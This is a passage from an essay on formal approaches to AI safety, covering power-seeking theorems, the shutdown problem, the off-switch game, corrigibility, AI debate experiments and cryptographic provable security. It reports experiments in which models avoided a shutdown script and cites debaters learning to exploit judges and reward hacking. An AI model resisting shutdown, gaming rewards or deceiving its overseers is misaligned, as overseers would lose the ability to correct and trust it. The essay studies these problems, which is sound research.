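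Language models can now play these games, though not by proving theorems. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments removed and class names replaced. It was still right 84% of the time with every name in the code scrambled, so it was mostly following the logic rather than the labels.

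In another experiment, the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play repeated games and revised them after seeing the opponent's previous code. Some players were instructed to deceive where it helped. Their programs used feints but did not score much better than their opponents. These experiments test whether models can reason about code, not the theorem itself, because a model that misjudges one program in eight has no guarantee against exploitation like FairBot's.

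### Why most goals favour keeping options open

A common argument for worrying about advanced AI is that almost any goal gives an agent some reason to gain resources and stay switched on. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this for finite Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and a policy specifies what the agent does in each. A policy is optimal if no other policy collects more reward over time.

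Suppose an agent can go left, to a single final state X, or right, where it can choose between final states Y and Z. It stays in the final state forever and cares only about its long-run average reward, so only that state's reward matters. If the three rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, ties have probability zero and, by symmetry, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. The best state is therefore on the right two times in three. If X is shutdown and the right branch leads to a thousand final states instead of two, an optimal agent avoids shutdown 1,000 times in 1,001.

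The rewards need not be random. Any three different rewards, say 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to X, Y and Z in six ways, and in four of them the largest reward is on the right. Turner and colleagues generalised this to larger environments. Roughly, if the long-run outcomes on one branch include a relabelled copy of those on another, at least as many relabellings of any reward function favour the larger branch as favour the smaller one.

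"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines an agent's power in a state as, roughly, the best reward it can get from then on, averaged over possible reward functions. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an inescapable state has power 1/2, while a state from which the agent can choose freely between two permanent outcomes has power 2/3. In the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, so staying alive is better under most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

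These results hold for optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues proved that agents following such policies tend to keep their options open, but only conjectured that they would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) objects to the counting itself. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave, where it only does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either designers can make an agent safe by adding many pointless states, or a sensible agent would treat those states as much the same, in which case counting them separately was a mistake. Thorstad also notes that an agent maximises its own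 reward function, so we learn little about its behaviour from what it would do under a shuffled version.

These are good objections to reading the two-thirds as the probability that a real AI will resist shutdown. Turner and colleagues recognise that nobody chooses an AI's goals by shuffling rewards, though they add that a reward function without bad incentives may be hard to find. The theorem better supports the weaker claim that a designer who knows nothing about an optimal agent's goals should not expect it to accept shutdown.

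*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli, extended the argument from optimal agents to a range of other decision rules. The argument depends on whether changing the agent's goal would easily redirect it to different outcomes. This is true, for example, of an agent that picks at random among all plans that are good enough.

Turner nevertheless later wrote that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. Another researcher had objected that optimal behaviour in anything like the real world would need infinite computation and had little to do with trained systems. Turner defended it at the time as a useful simplification, but later called ignoring the objection a serious error. In modern training, reward mainly controls how strongly each experience changes the network's weights, so the network need not end up with reward as its goal.

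Counting possible functions can also give badly wrong predictions about what training produces. There are 100 million ways to pair two numbers of up to four digits. Nearly all functions that give the right sum for 992 of these pairs give the wrong sum for most of the others, yet a network trained on 992 sums can learn to add. Turner still thinks the theorems are informative about systems that plan with a utility function of their own.

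### Why an agent might resist shutdown

Shutdown can be a problem even for an agent with one modest goal. Conitzer, in *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, uses the standard example of a machine whose objective is to fetch coffee. If it is intelligent enough, it will understand that it cannot succeed once someone switches it off.

Suppose a machine assigns a utility of 1 to fetching the coffee and 0 to failing, and there is a 10% chance that someone will press its off button on the way. The expected utility is then 0.9 for leaving the button alone and 1 for disabling it. Compensating the machine with utility for being shut down doesn't help much. If the compensation is below 1, the machine still gains by disabling the button, and if it is above 1, the machine gains by getting someone to press it. At exactly 1, the machine is indifferent, so it has no reason to keep the button working.

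The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general result, which Thorstad (2026) restates in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. It concerns an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to stop anyone pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Thornley makes six assumptions, including that the agent's preferences are transitive (if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z) and that it plans by predicting its own later choices. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button isn't pressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and one with the opposite preference will reliably try to cause it.

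One of the six assumptions is that the agent does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens as a result. The theorem would not apply to an agent that disliked tampering for its own sake. Thorstad also gives the example of a dog that picks up something revolting on a walk and drops it when asked. The dog would rather eat it, but its preference can be different once its owner has asked.

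Experiments so far are hard to interpret. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues had thirteen models work through a list of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind then found that telling three leading models exactly how to comply stopped the behaviour completely. As Thorstad argues, these results are weak evidence that models will resist shutdown when they understand the request. The models may have put the task first because nobody had clearly told them otherwise.

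### Making the agent unsure what people want

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the off-switch game, in which a maximising agent has a reason to accept shutdown. A robot is considering an action whose value to a human is *u*, which the human knows and the robot does not. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. Acting is worth the expected value of *u*, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the action only when *u* is positive, so waiting is worth the expected value of max(*u*, 0), which is never lower than the value of acting at once or switching off.

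For example, let *u* be +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, while waiting has an expected value of 6, because the human blocks the action when *u* is −10. The robot has an incentive to let the human have an off switch because the human has information that the robot lacks.

The result depends on the human being reliable. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability *q*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*q*, which is less than 2 once *q* exceeds 0.4. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, it waits only if the human errs less than 5% of the time. In this example, the robot defers only while the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that becomes very confident therefore stops deferring, even when its confidence is misplaced and people would most want to switch it off.

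*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) extends the game to several agents and finds that uncertainty makes them accept correction in particular cases. When neither the human nor the robot sees everything, giving the human more information can make the robot less willing to defer to the human.

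### Ranking safety above the task

Nate Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015 that an agent should be *corrigible*, meaning that it accepts correction whatever its goal. It should shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, never prevent anyone from pressing the button, never cause its own shutdown, make sure that any agents it builds also follow these rules, and otherwise pursue its task.

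*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proved that no single reward function can meet all five conditions across a certain class of environments. These environments include an action that replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the highest normal reward, and catastrophes that the reward function scores as positive, so it isn't surprising that an agent maximising such a reward misbehaves.

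Nayebi's positive result is more useful. It gives the agent five utilities instead of one, covering, in order of priority, deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The agent maximises their weighted sum, with weights far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a safety violation. In a one-round game, waiting for permission scores +1 on deference, while acting without it or switching itself off scores −1. Nayebi requires the weighted difference between these scores to be larger than the most the agent could gain on truthfulness, impact and the task combined. An optimal agent therefore always waits, even where the ordinary off-switch robot would not.

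The agent's deference is unsurprising, because the designer has put it into the utilities by hand. The theorem is useful because it shows that the five parts fit together and that small errors need not make the agent fail. If the learned utilities and the agent's planning are slightly wrong, the chance of a violation in the one-round game grows at most in proportion to the error. But this bound requires the learned utilities to be nearly right for every possible history, including ones unlike anything in training. Nayebi describes what remains as the ordinary machine-learning problem of data coverage and generalisation, but that problem is very large.

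Corrigible agents can also do harm, because a human may approve a bad action. To guarantee that people benefit overall, Nayebi therefore assumes that the human always chooses shutdown when the action looks worse than stopping. Thorstad adds that technical solutions to the shutdown problem tend to reduce performance a lot. An agent that has to wait for permission would often be slower than one that doesn't.

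### Must a rational agent maximise utility?

Thornley proposes dropping one assumption behind expected-utility maximisation, that an agent can compare any two outcomes. An agent's preferences are incomplete if, for some pair of outcomes, it neither prefers one nor considers them equally good. Someone exactly indifferent between two jobs will choose whichever offers an extra dollar, but the dollar will probably not sway someone who cannot compare a career in law with one in music.

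Thornley suggests training agents to have no preference between an early shutdown and a late one, but to prefer better results when the shutdown time is the same. Given a shutdown at noon, the coffee machine would prefer making two cups to making one. But it would have no preference between making one cup before a shutdown at noon and making five before a shutdown at six, so it would have no reason to give anything up to delay the shutdown. In practice, its actions only change the chance of a shutdown, so the argument also needs an assumption about how it chooses between gambles. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for combining incomplete preferences with uncertainty about what people want.

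Many researchers doubted that capable agents could have such preferences because of coherence arguments. These are meant to show that an agent must act as if it maximised expected utility, or else make choices that leave it worse off for certain. The argument works well against circular preferences. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a penny for each swap round the circle and end up where it started, with three pennies fewer.

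The money-pump argument works less well against incomplete preferences. Suppose an agent prefers good coffee to bad coffee but cannot compare either with tea. It might swap the good coffee for tea and then the tea for bad coffee, and end up with something worse than it had. But it can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down, in which case it keeps the tea. The classic theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage do not show that a rational agent must have complete preferences, because they assume completeness as an axiom.

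Defenders of coherence reply that an agent with incomplete preferences can sometimes do better on average by committing in advance to certain trades, and that a capable agent might make its preferences complete this way. That may well happen, but it is a prediction about how agents develop that nobody has proved for agents in general. The strict claim that any agent without a utility function must accept a sure loss is false.

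Even where the claim holds, we can predict little from it without knowing what sort of utility function the agent has. If utility can depend on the whole history of the world, any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to histories in which the agent behaves that way and 0 to all others. A robot that always lets people switch it off is a utility maximiser in this sense. To predict that an agent will resist shutdown, we must also assume that it cares about results such as getting coffee.

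### What a competent agent must know

Savage's theorem uses an agent's choices to attribute to it a utility function and beliefs, which need not be true. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that one might be able to fit beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts purely at random. They therefore assume that the agent succeeds at enough different tasks, without assuming anything about its rationality, and prove that its behaviour must then contain accurate information about its environment.

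The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. When it takes action *a* in state *s*, it moves to state *s′* with a fixed probability P. Each goal is a sequence of at most *n* steps, or a choice between such sequences, and the agent responds to each goal in a fixed way. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, so δ is the largest fraction by which it can fall short.

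Anyone who can observe how this agent responds to different goals can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method resembles working out a coin's bias by watching a good gambler. An observer offers the gambler a choice between betting on at most 30 heads in 100 tosses and betting on more than 30, then repeats the offer with other numbers. The number at which the gambler switches sides shows roughly how often the coin lands heads. Richens and colleagues offer the agent similar either-or goals about how often an action will lead to a particular state, and the agent's first move shows which one it is pursuing.

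If a transition has probability 0.5, a perfect agent pursuing goals of 51 steps is guaranteed to reveal that probability to within 0.1. Narrowing the error to 0.01 takes goals of 5,001 steps. An agent that achieves only half the best possible success rate still reveals the probability to within about 0.14 at 51 steps. But if the transition has a probability of one in a thousand, the permitted error at 51 steps is about six times that probability. An agent can therefore be very capable without knowing much about rare events. This limits one use that Richens and colleagues have in mind, extracting an agent's model of the world to check whether plans are safe, because the outcomes that matter most for safety may be rare.

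The theorem does not cover agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can behave optimally while revealing nothing about the probabilities. They also tested the method on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents did not meet the theorem's assumption because they failed completely at some goals. The recovered model's average error was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

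A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, though the estimates are less accurate for them, and to agents that cannot see the whole state of their environment. It also identifies what seems to me the main weakness of the original argument.

The goals used in the proof only require the agent to judge which of two events is more likely when it moves at random, not to navigate intelligently. An agent that reliably succeeds at such goals knows the probabilities almost by definition, so the theorem is less surprising than its title suggests. A similar result for goals like those people give to AI systems would be more informative.

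"Contain" also has a weak meaning here. Richens and colleagues proved that the agent's responses to goals determine a model of the environment, but they say the agent might not use this model to plan. Finding out whether it does requires looking inside the particular agent.

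## What has cryptography contributed?

An encryption scheme has to withstand attackers its designers will never meet, including some who use methods nobody has invented yet. Cryptographers can't study these attackers one at a time, so since the early 1980s they have proved theorems about all of them at once. The theorems assume only a limit on how much the attacker can compute, so they apply even if the attacker is irrational or has inconsistent preferences. Some alignment researchers hope to treat an untrustworthy AI the same way.

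### Security as a game

A cryptographer defines security as a game, builds a scheme, and then proves that anyone who wins the game could also solve a problem that experts believe to be hard. This kind of proof is called a reduction.

In one standard game for encryption, the attacker chooses two messages of equal length. A referee tosses a coin to pick one, encrypts it and gives the attacker the result, and the attacker guesses which message was encrypted. Random guessing is right half the time. The encryption scheme is secure if no efficient attacker is right noticeably more often than that.

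This definition requires a public-key encryption scheme to add randomness, as Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali pointed out when they introduced this style of definition in 1982. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message but only the key's owner can decrypt it. If a given message always produced the same encrypted text, the attacker could encrypt both messages and see which result matched.

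A simple scheme for sending one secret message uses a generator G, a program that stretches a short random key *k* into a long string G(*k*). The sender flips each bit of the message where G(*k*) has a 1 in the same position. The assumption is that no efficient program can tell G's output from truly random bits.

Suppose an attacker wins the game against this scheme with probability 1/2 + ε. We can use this attacker to build a detector for G. Given a string *r*, the detector runs the game with *r* in place of G(*k*). If *r* is truly random, the encrypted text is random and carries no information about the message, so the attacker wins exactly half the time. If *r* came from G, the attacker wins with probability 1/2 + ε. The detector outputs "G" whenever the attacker wins, so it is right more often than chance, which contradicts the assumption.

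A typical security proof in cryptography doesn't depend on how the attacker works, so it covers a person, a hand-written program and a neural network equally well. This generality is easy to achieve because the proof only has to run the attacker. The scheme itself is completely specific, since its designers chose every detail. A theorem about all advanced AI systems would be harder to prove because it would have to be general about the systems themselves.

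In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), the alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy hopes for similar proofs about AI designs. In Kosoy's view, such a proof would reduce the problem to becoming confident in a model's assumptions, which is easier than checking a long series of informal steps that may hide assumptions of their own. Kosoy does not expect certainty, and people would still have to check that the assumptions held in practice, just as a secure login system does not protect someone whose password is their birthday.

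### How much a reduction guarantees

The reduction above loses nothing, since breaking the scheme is as hard as breaking the generator. Many reductions are looser. A proof about digital signatures, for example, may rely on guessing in advance which of about a billion (2³⁰) messages the attacker will forge a signature on. The guess is right once in 2³⁰ attempts, so an attack that takes *t* operations can be turned into a way to solve the hard problem in about 2³⁰ · *t* operations.

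Suppose that the hard problem takes at least 2¹²⁸ operations, which cryptographers call 128-bit security. Then 2³⁰ · *t* ≥ 2¹²⁸, so *t* ≥ 2⁹⁸. The proof guarantees only 98-bit security, which is about a billion times fewer operations. If the reduction lost a factor of 2⁶⁰, the proof would guarantee only 68-bit security, and a well-funded attacker can perform 2⁶⁸ operations.

The scheme may still have 128-bit security, even if the proof is too weak to establish it. The weak proof does not imply that anyone has an attack that takes 2⁹⁸ operations. To guarantee 128 bits, the designers would have to start from a 158-bit problem, which usually means longer keys and slower software.

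### Attacks outside the model

In 2004 the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes published a well-known criticism of "provable security". They argued that designers often advertised a proof but chose key sizes as if its reduction lost no security. They also argued that proofs could be wrong, and that even a correct proof did not rule out attacks outside its security model.

The encryption method OAEP illustrates both of these problems. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published it in 1994 with a security proof. In 2001 Victor Shoup found a gap in the proof that experts had overlooked. Other cryptographers soon repaired the proof for the way people actually used OAEP, though with a looser reduction. In the same year, James Manger showed how to decrypt a message by sending about a thousand altered versions of it to a server, if the server revealed which of its internal checks each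 one had failed. In the security game, the attacker learns only that a message was invalid, so the theorem, though true, did not cover servers that revealed more.

Defenders of provable security, including the theorist Oded Goldreich, replied forcefully that an error in a proof is a reason to check proofs rather than do without them. Cryptographers can extend a model to cover attacks that fall outside it, and they have since defined games in which the attacker learns some of what a device leaks. Schemes without proofs are open to the same leaks and to other attacks. For example, in 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher broke the method that OAEP was meant to replace, using a type of attack that OAEP's game covers.

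These are good reasons to prefer schemes with proofs. But cryptographers often learned what their models omitted when someone attacked a real product, and then they fixed it. People may not get a second attempt with an AI system more capable than they are, so an omission from the model would be more serious.

### From interactive proofs to debate

In 1985 Goldwasser, Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may be lying. For example, you can convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. The friend hides the balls, swaps them or not at random, shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and your chance of answering correctly 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million, so 20 correct answers convince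 the friend that the colours differ.

Adi Shamir later proved that an efficient verifier can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE this way. PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, however long the computation takes. One example is finding the best move in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

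*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) adapted the idea to AI. Two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which one said the most useful true things. The game is zero-sum, so the debaters can't both gain by colluding within it. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

With optimal play, a debate between two AIs lets an efficient judge settle any question in PSPACE. Without help, a judge H can answer only the questions it can settle directly. If one AI can supply evidence *x* about a question *q*, H can also settle whether there is an *x* for which it accepts (*q*, *x*). If a second AI can reply with *y*, H can settle whether there is an *x* such that it accepts (*q*, *x*, *y*) for every *y*. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every", and by a standard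 theorem, formulas of this kind cover all of PSPACE if the number of turns can grow with the length of the question.

For example, suppose Alice claims there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. Alice must also say how many lie below 500. If she correctly says 95, she is claiming 74 in the upper half, which actually has 73. Bob points to the upper half, and Alice must divide that claim between 500–750 and 750–1,000. After about ten such steps the dispute is about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. For numbers of up to 1,000 binary digits, the debate takes about 1,000 steps, although there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ numbers to count.

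Irving and colleagues called these arguments "analogies only". They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, in which the judge was an image classifier given only a few pixels. Two agents argued for different digits by choosing which pixels to reveal. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

Debate uses two provers, although Shamir's theorem needs only one, because interactive proofs apply to tasks with a precise mathematical definition. Human judgement has no such definition, and a protocol can use it only through people's answers to questions. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that Shamir's theorem is false in general for computations that rely on answers of this kind. Competition between provers makes efficient checking possible again.

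### Debaters with limited computation

The 2018 theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computation. This is a serious weakness, because a real honest debater will lose if telling the truth takes vastly more computation than lying. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore required the honest debater to win using not much more computation than the task itself takes, even against a liar with unlimited computation.

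In the simplest debate protocol, debater A writes out every step of the task, B names a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If A is honest, every step survives checking. If A has lied, B can find a bad step by redoing the work. The debaters may have to go through a contract of 10,000 clauses, but a human judge needs to look at only one.

People don't always answer consistently, so another version has A estimate the probability of each answer. For example, A might exclude a study from a review of caffeine research because it estimates that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in the method. If B objects, the organisers ask a number of people, and A wins if the proportion who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

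This version requires that small errors do not accumulate too much. If the probability of each human answer changes by at most ε, the probability of the final answer must change by at most *K*ε. The number of human judgements then grows with *K*², regardless of the length of the task. In a task of a million steps, *K* has to be far below 1,000 to save any human effort. With the constants in the published protocol, even *K* = 1 requires millions of judgements of the disputed step, though a better analysis might reduce this number.

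The main limitation is that the AI must be able to write out an argument that people could in principle check from beginning to end. The theorem doesn't cover an AI that reaches a correct conclusion without such an argument. The protocol also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately and that these judgements are the right standard. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens if people are wrong about some questions.

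A more recent theoretical paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), counts how much of a debate the judge has to read. For any problem that debate can settle efficiently, the amount grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so squaring that length would double the reading.

### Obfuscated arguments

Writing out a whole argument takes a lot of work, and the original debates avoided this by examining one branch at a time. But this lets a liar hide an error where nobody can find it. Suppose that *x* is the product of two enormous primes. A quick test shows that *x* is not prime, but no known efficient method finds its factors on an ordinary computer. A dishonest debater claims that *x* is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that each range contains none. Both debaters know that one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't win because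 they can't identify which one.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes what the honest side has to do. The prover, Alice, divides her claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, only has to give the probability that each subclaim is true. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and defends that subclaim in the next round. She earns a reward if she is right about the direction of Bob's error.

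If one of *q* subclaims is false and neither Alice nor Bob knows which, Bob gives each a 1/*q* chance of being false. Alice can't do much better, so she has almost nothing to gain from challenging him. In general, Bob can find probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth, though how much computation he needs depends on how much she has. An honest Bob can therefore win on average even when Alice's argument is obscure.

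An honest Alice needs more favourable conditions. She must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and her argument must be *stable*. This means that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for some modest number ρ. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works. A quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all of its 100 steps to be right, ρ is 100, so the protocol handles long chains of deductions badly. Alice loses if she has no stable argument for a true claim, so the protocol errs towards rejecting truths rather than accepting falsehoods, which is safer.

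As with a loose reduction, however, the guarantee is quantitatively weak. An honest Alice can expect an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the depth of the argument. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 5, this is 1/4,096, while the last round alone can have a payoff of up to 1. Training would therefore have to detect a very small difference in reward. Bob's computation also grows in proportion to 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims Alice offers at a time. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion.

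The first version of the paper also had an error in its main theorem, because it defined stability incorrectly. Three of the current authors found and corrected it, and the new version appeared in July 2026. An alignment proof can contain the same sort of mistake as the OAEP proof, and readers can find it the same way.

Even a correct theorem of this kind shows only which behaviour wins the debate game. It doesn't show that training will produce that behaviour, or that an AI that argues honestly when rewarded for it will also be honest outside a debate.

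### Debate with human and model judges

Whether lying is harder than refuting a lie depends on the particular judges and debaters. Most early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), members of New York University's debate team argued about short stories that the judges could not read, and could support their claims by revealing short excerpts. Judges did better with debate than with "consultancy", in which a single expert argues for one answer, right or wrong.

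*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports a similar experiment with language models as the debaters. With no help, human judges were right 60% of the time and weaker model judges 48%. Consultancy raised these figures to 78% and 54%, and debate raised them to 88% and 76%. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Supporters of debate would hope for this result, because training makes an AI more persuasive.

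Later results were weaker. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), stronger debaters improved the judge's accuracy only slightly. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found a benefit from training models to debate, but most of debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when the judge heard two consultants, one for each side. Much of the benefit may therefore come from hearing both sides rather than from the rebuttals that the theory relies on.

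In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments before non-expert judges, about half of whom started with a false belief about the topic. Neither debater was given any secret text. The experiments involved 507 people. Debate raised the accuracy of individual human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference. A confidence-weighted vote among several judges did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

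Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of model judges. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance. The accuracy of model judges matters because human time is expensive, and any large training run would probably use models for most of the judging.

The human result is encouraging in direction but not in size. Each question had two possible answers, so random guessing would score 50%. The debates were short, with three turns of at most 100 words per side, and nobody had trained these debaters to win. Training could help or hurt. Carro and colleagues cite one 2026 experiment in which debate training reduced reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the designers wanted), and another in which debaters learned to exploit the weaknesses of the model that judged them.

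### An institute for safety by design

Some of the people who developed provable security now want to apply its methods to AI directly. Goldwasser, the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Adam Tauman Kalai founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Kalai left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to help found it. In their approach, called "safe by design", researchers first specify the safety properties, then build mechanisms whose guarantees they can analyse before anyone deploys the system.

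RESI's founders argue that testing can find failures but can't show that an important class of failures is absent. They compare AI safety today to early encryption, when people patched ciphers after they were broken, and to early aviation, when engineers fixed aircraft after test flights went wrong. Encryption improved when researchers found precise definitions of security and inventions that satisfied them. RESI plans to look for both together, since a new protocol can suggest the right definition and an impossibility result can show that a problem needs reformulating. Cryptographers have already proved some impossibility results, showing that no efficient test can detect certain flaws and that filters on what a model says have limits.

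RESI's answer to whether this approach is fast enough begins "It has to be", which expresses a need, not a forecast. RESI then argues more convincingly that foundational fields can move quickly once the right people work on the right questions, that AI tools can speed up the research, and that definitions and partial results can be useful for current systems along the way. But MIRI also gathered talented people around foundational questions, and it gave up largely because the work was too slow. RESI's main advantage over MIRI is probably that AI can now do much more of the mathematics.

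The founders also answer the objection that nobody can study systems that don't yet exist. Researchers can study the constraints that any such system must satisfy, and ask what can be designed as well as how existing systems behave. Modern cryptography, for example, did not come mainly from studying the ciphers of its time.

This is right about cryptography, but cryptographers had the advantage of being able to define success precisely, because an attacker either guesses the hidden message or doesn't. Nobody has an equally clear definition of "the AI does what people intend". Debate uses human judgement as the standard instead, so it inherits all the faults of that judgement. RESI may do best with narrower goals, such as checking that an AI has carried out a delegated computation correctly, where a precise definition looks possible. Verification and delegation are among the first topics it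 is considering.

### What happens when an assumption fails

A reduction is only as useful as the assumption behind it. In November 2026, Anthropic published results by an internal Claude model that changed the status of one of cryptography's most important assumptions.

Many schemes meant to resist quantum computers use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Most of them rely on a problem called learning with errors (LWE), which is to find secret whole numbers from many equations that are each slightly wrong. School algebra solves exact equations easily, but it multiplies small errors until they are too large to recover the answer. In the structured versions, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, the coefficients follow a pattern, so a short list of numbers can stand for a large block of equations. This makes keys smaller, but it also gives attackers a pattern to exploit.

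A 2012 paper claimed "very strong hardness guarantees" for Ring-LWE, based on a reduction from problems about ideal lattices, a special family of lattices. In June 2026, Daniel Bernstein wrote on *The cr.yp.to blog* that attacks had damaged ideal lattices so much that no expert would advocate relying on them as a foundation for security. The reduction still held, but there was much less reason to believe its premise that the ideal-lattice problems are hard.

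The November attack is a quantum algorithm for some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. For a fixed number of structured components, its running time is *n*^O(log *n*), where *n* is the size of each component. Leaving out all constants, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 would raise the running time of an exponential attack from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹² steps, but that of an *n*^(log₂ *n*) attack only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. To reach 2¹²⁸, designers would need to make *n* about ten times as large as 256. In *Now It Can Be Told*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) concludes that these problems can no longer count as hard for quantum computers, and recalls asking in 2022 why the standards did not use less structured lattices and accept larger keys.

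The constants are enormous. Anthropic had shared the results two weeks earlier with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are still far beyond practical reach. These standards also keep *n* at 256 and add security by using more components, so the faster growth doesn't directly apply to them. CIRG expects the attack to improve but doesn't know whether it will ever need fewer operations than existing attacks at the sizes people use.

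The reductions are still correct, so anyone who could break a scheme based on Module-LWE could also solve Module-LWE. But they now guarantee much less against a quantum attacker, for whom solving Module-LWE is no longer exponentially hard. Confidence that the standards will resist quantum computers has to rest on estimates of how much computation particular attacks need at particular parameter sizes. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers and none on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthened the case for the unstructured schemes.

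This is a fairly good way for a guarantee to fail, because the proofs state their assumptions and cryptographers could tell immediately which schemes had lost support and against which attackers. Informal arguments that an AI system is safe rarely make this possible. But many cryptographic schemes rely on the same few assumptions, so one discovery can weaken them all.

Another result from 2026 shows that a guarantee's theoretical status can differ greatly from its practical security. In October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how quickly certain logic puzzles become harder as they grow. Every result that assumed the conjecture lost its premise. But according to Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the new algorithm just tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables or clauses, far more than any computer could store.

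The reverse happened with HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that also uses lattices. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced a better attack in July. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the estimated work needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ for the smallest version and from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ for a larger one. The attack still takes exponential time, so a theorem about exponential growth alone would still hold, even though the smallest version became easy to break.

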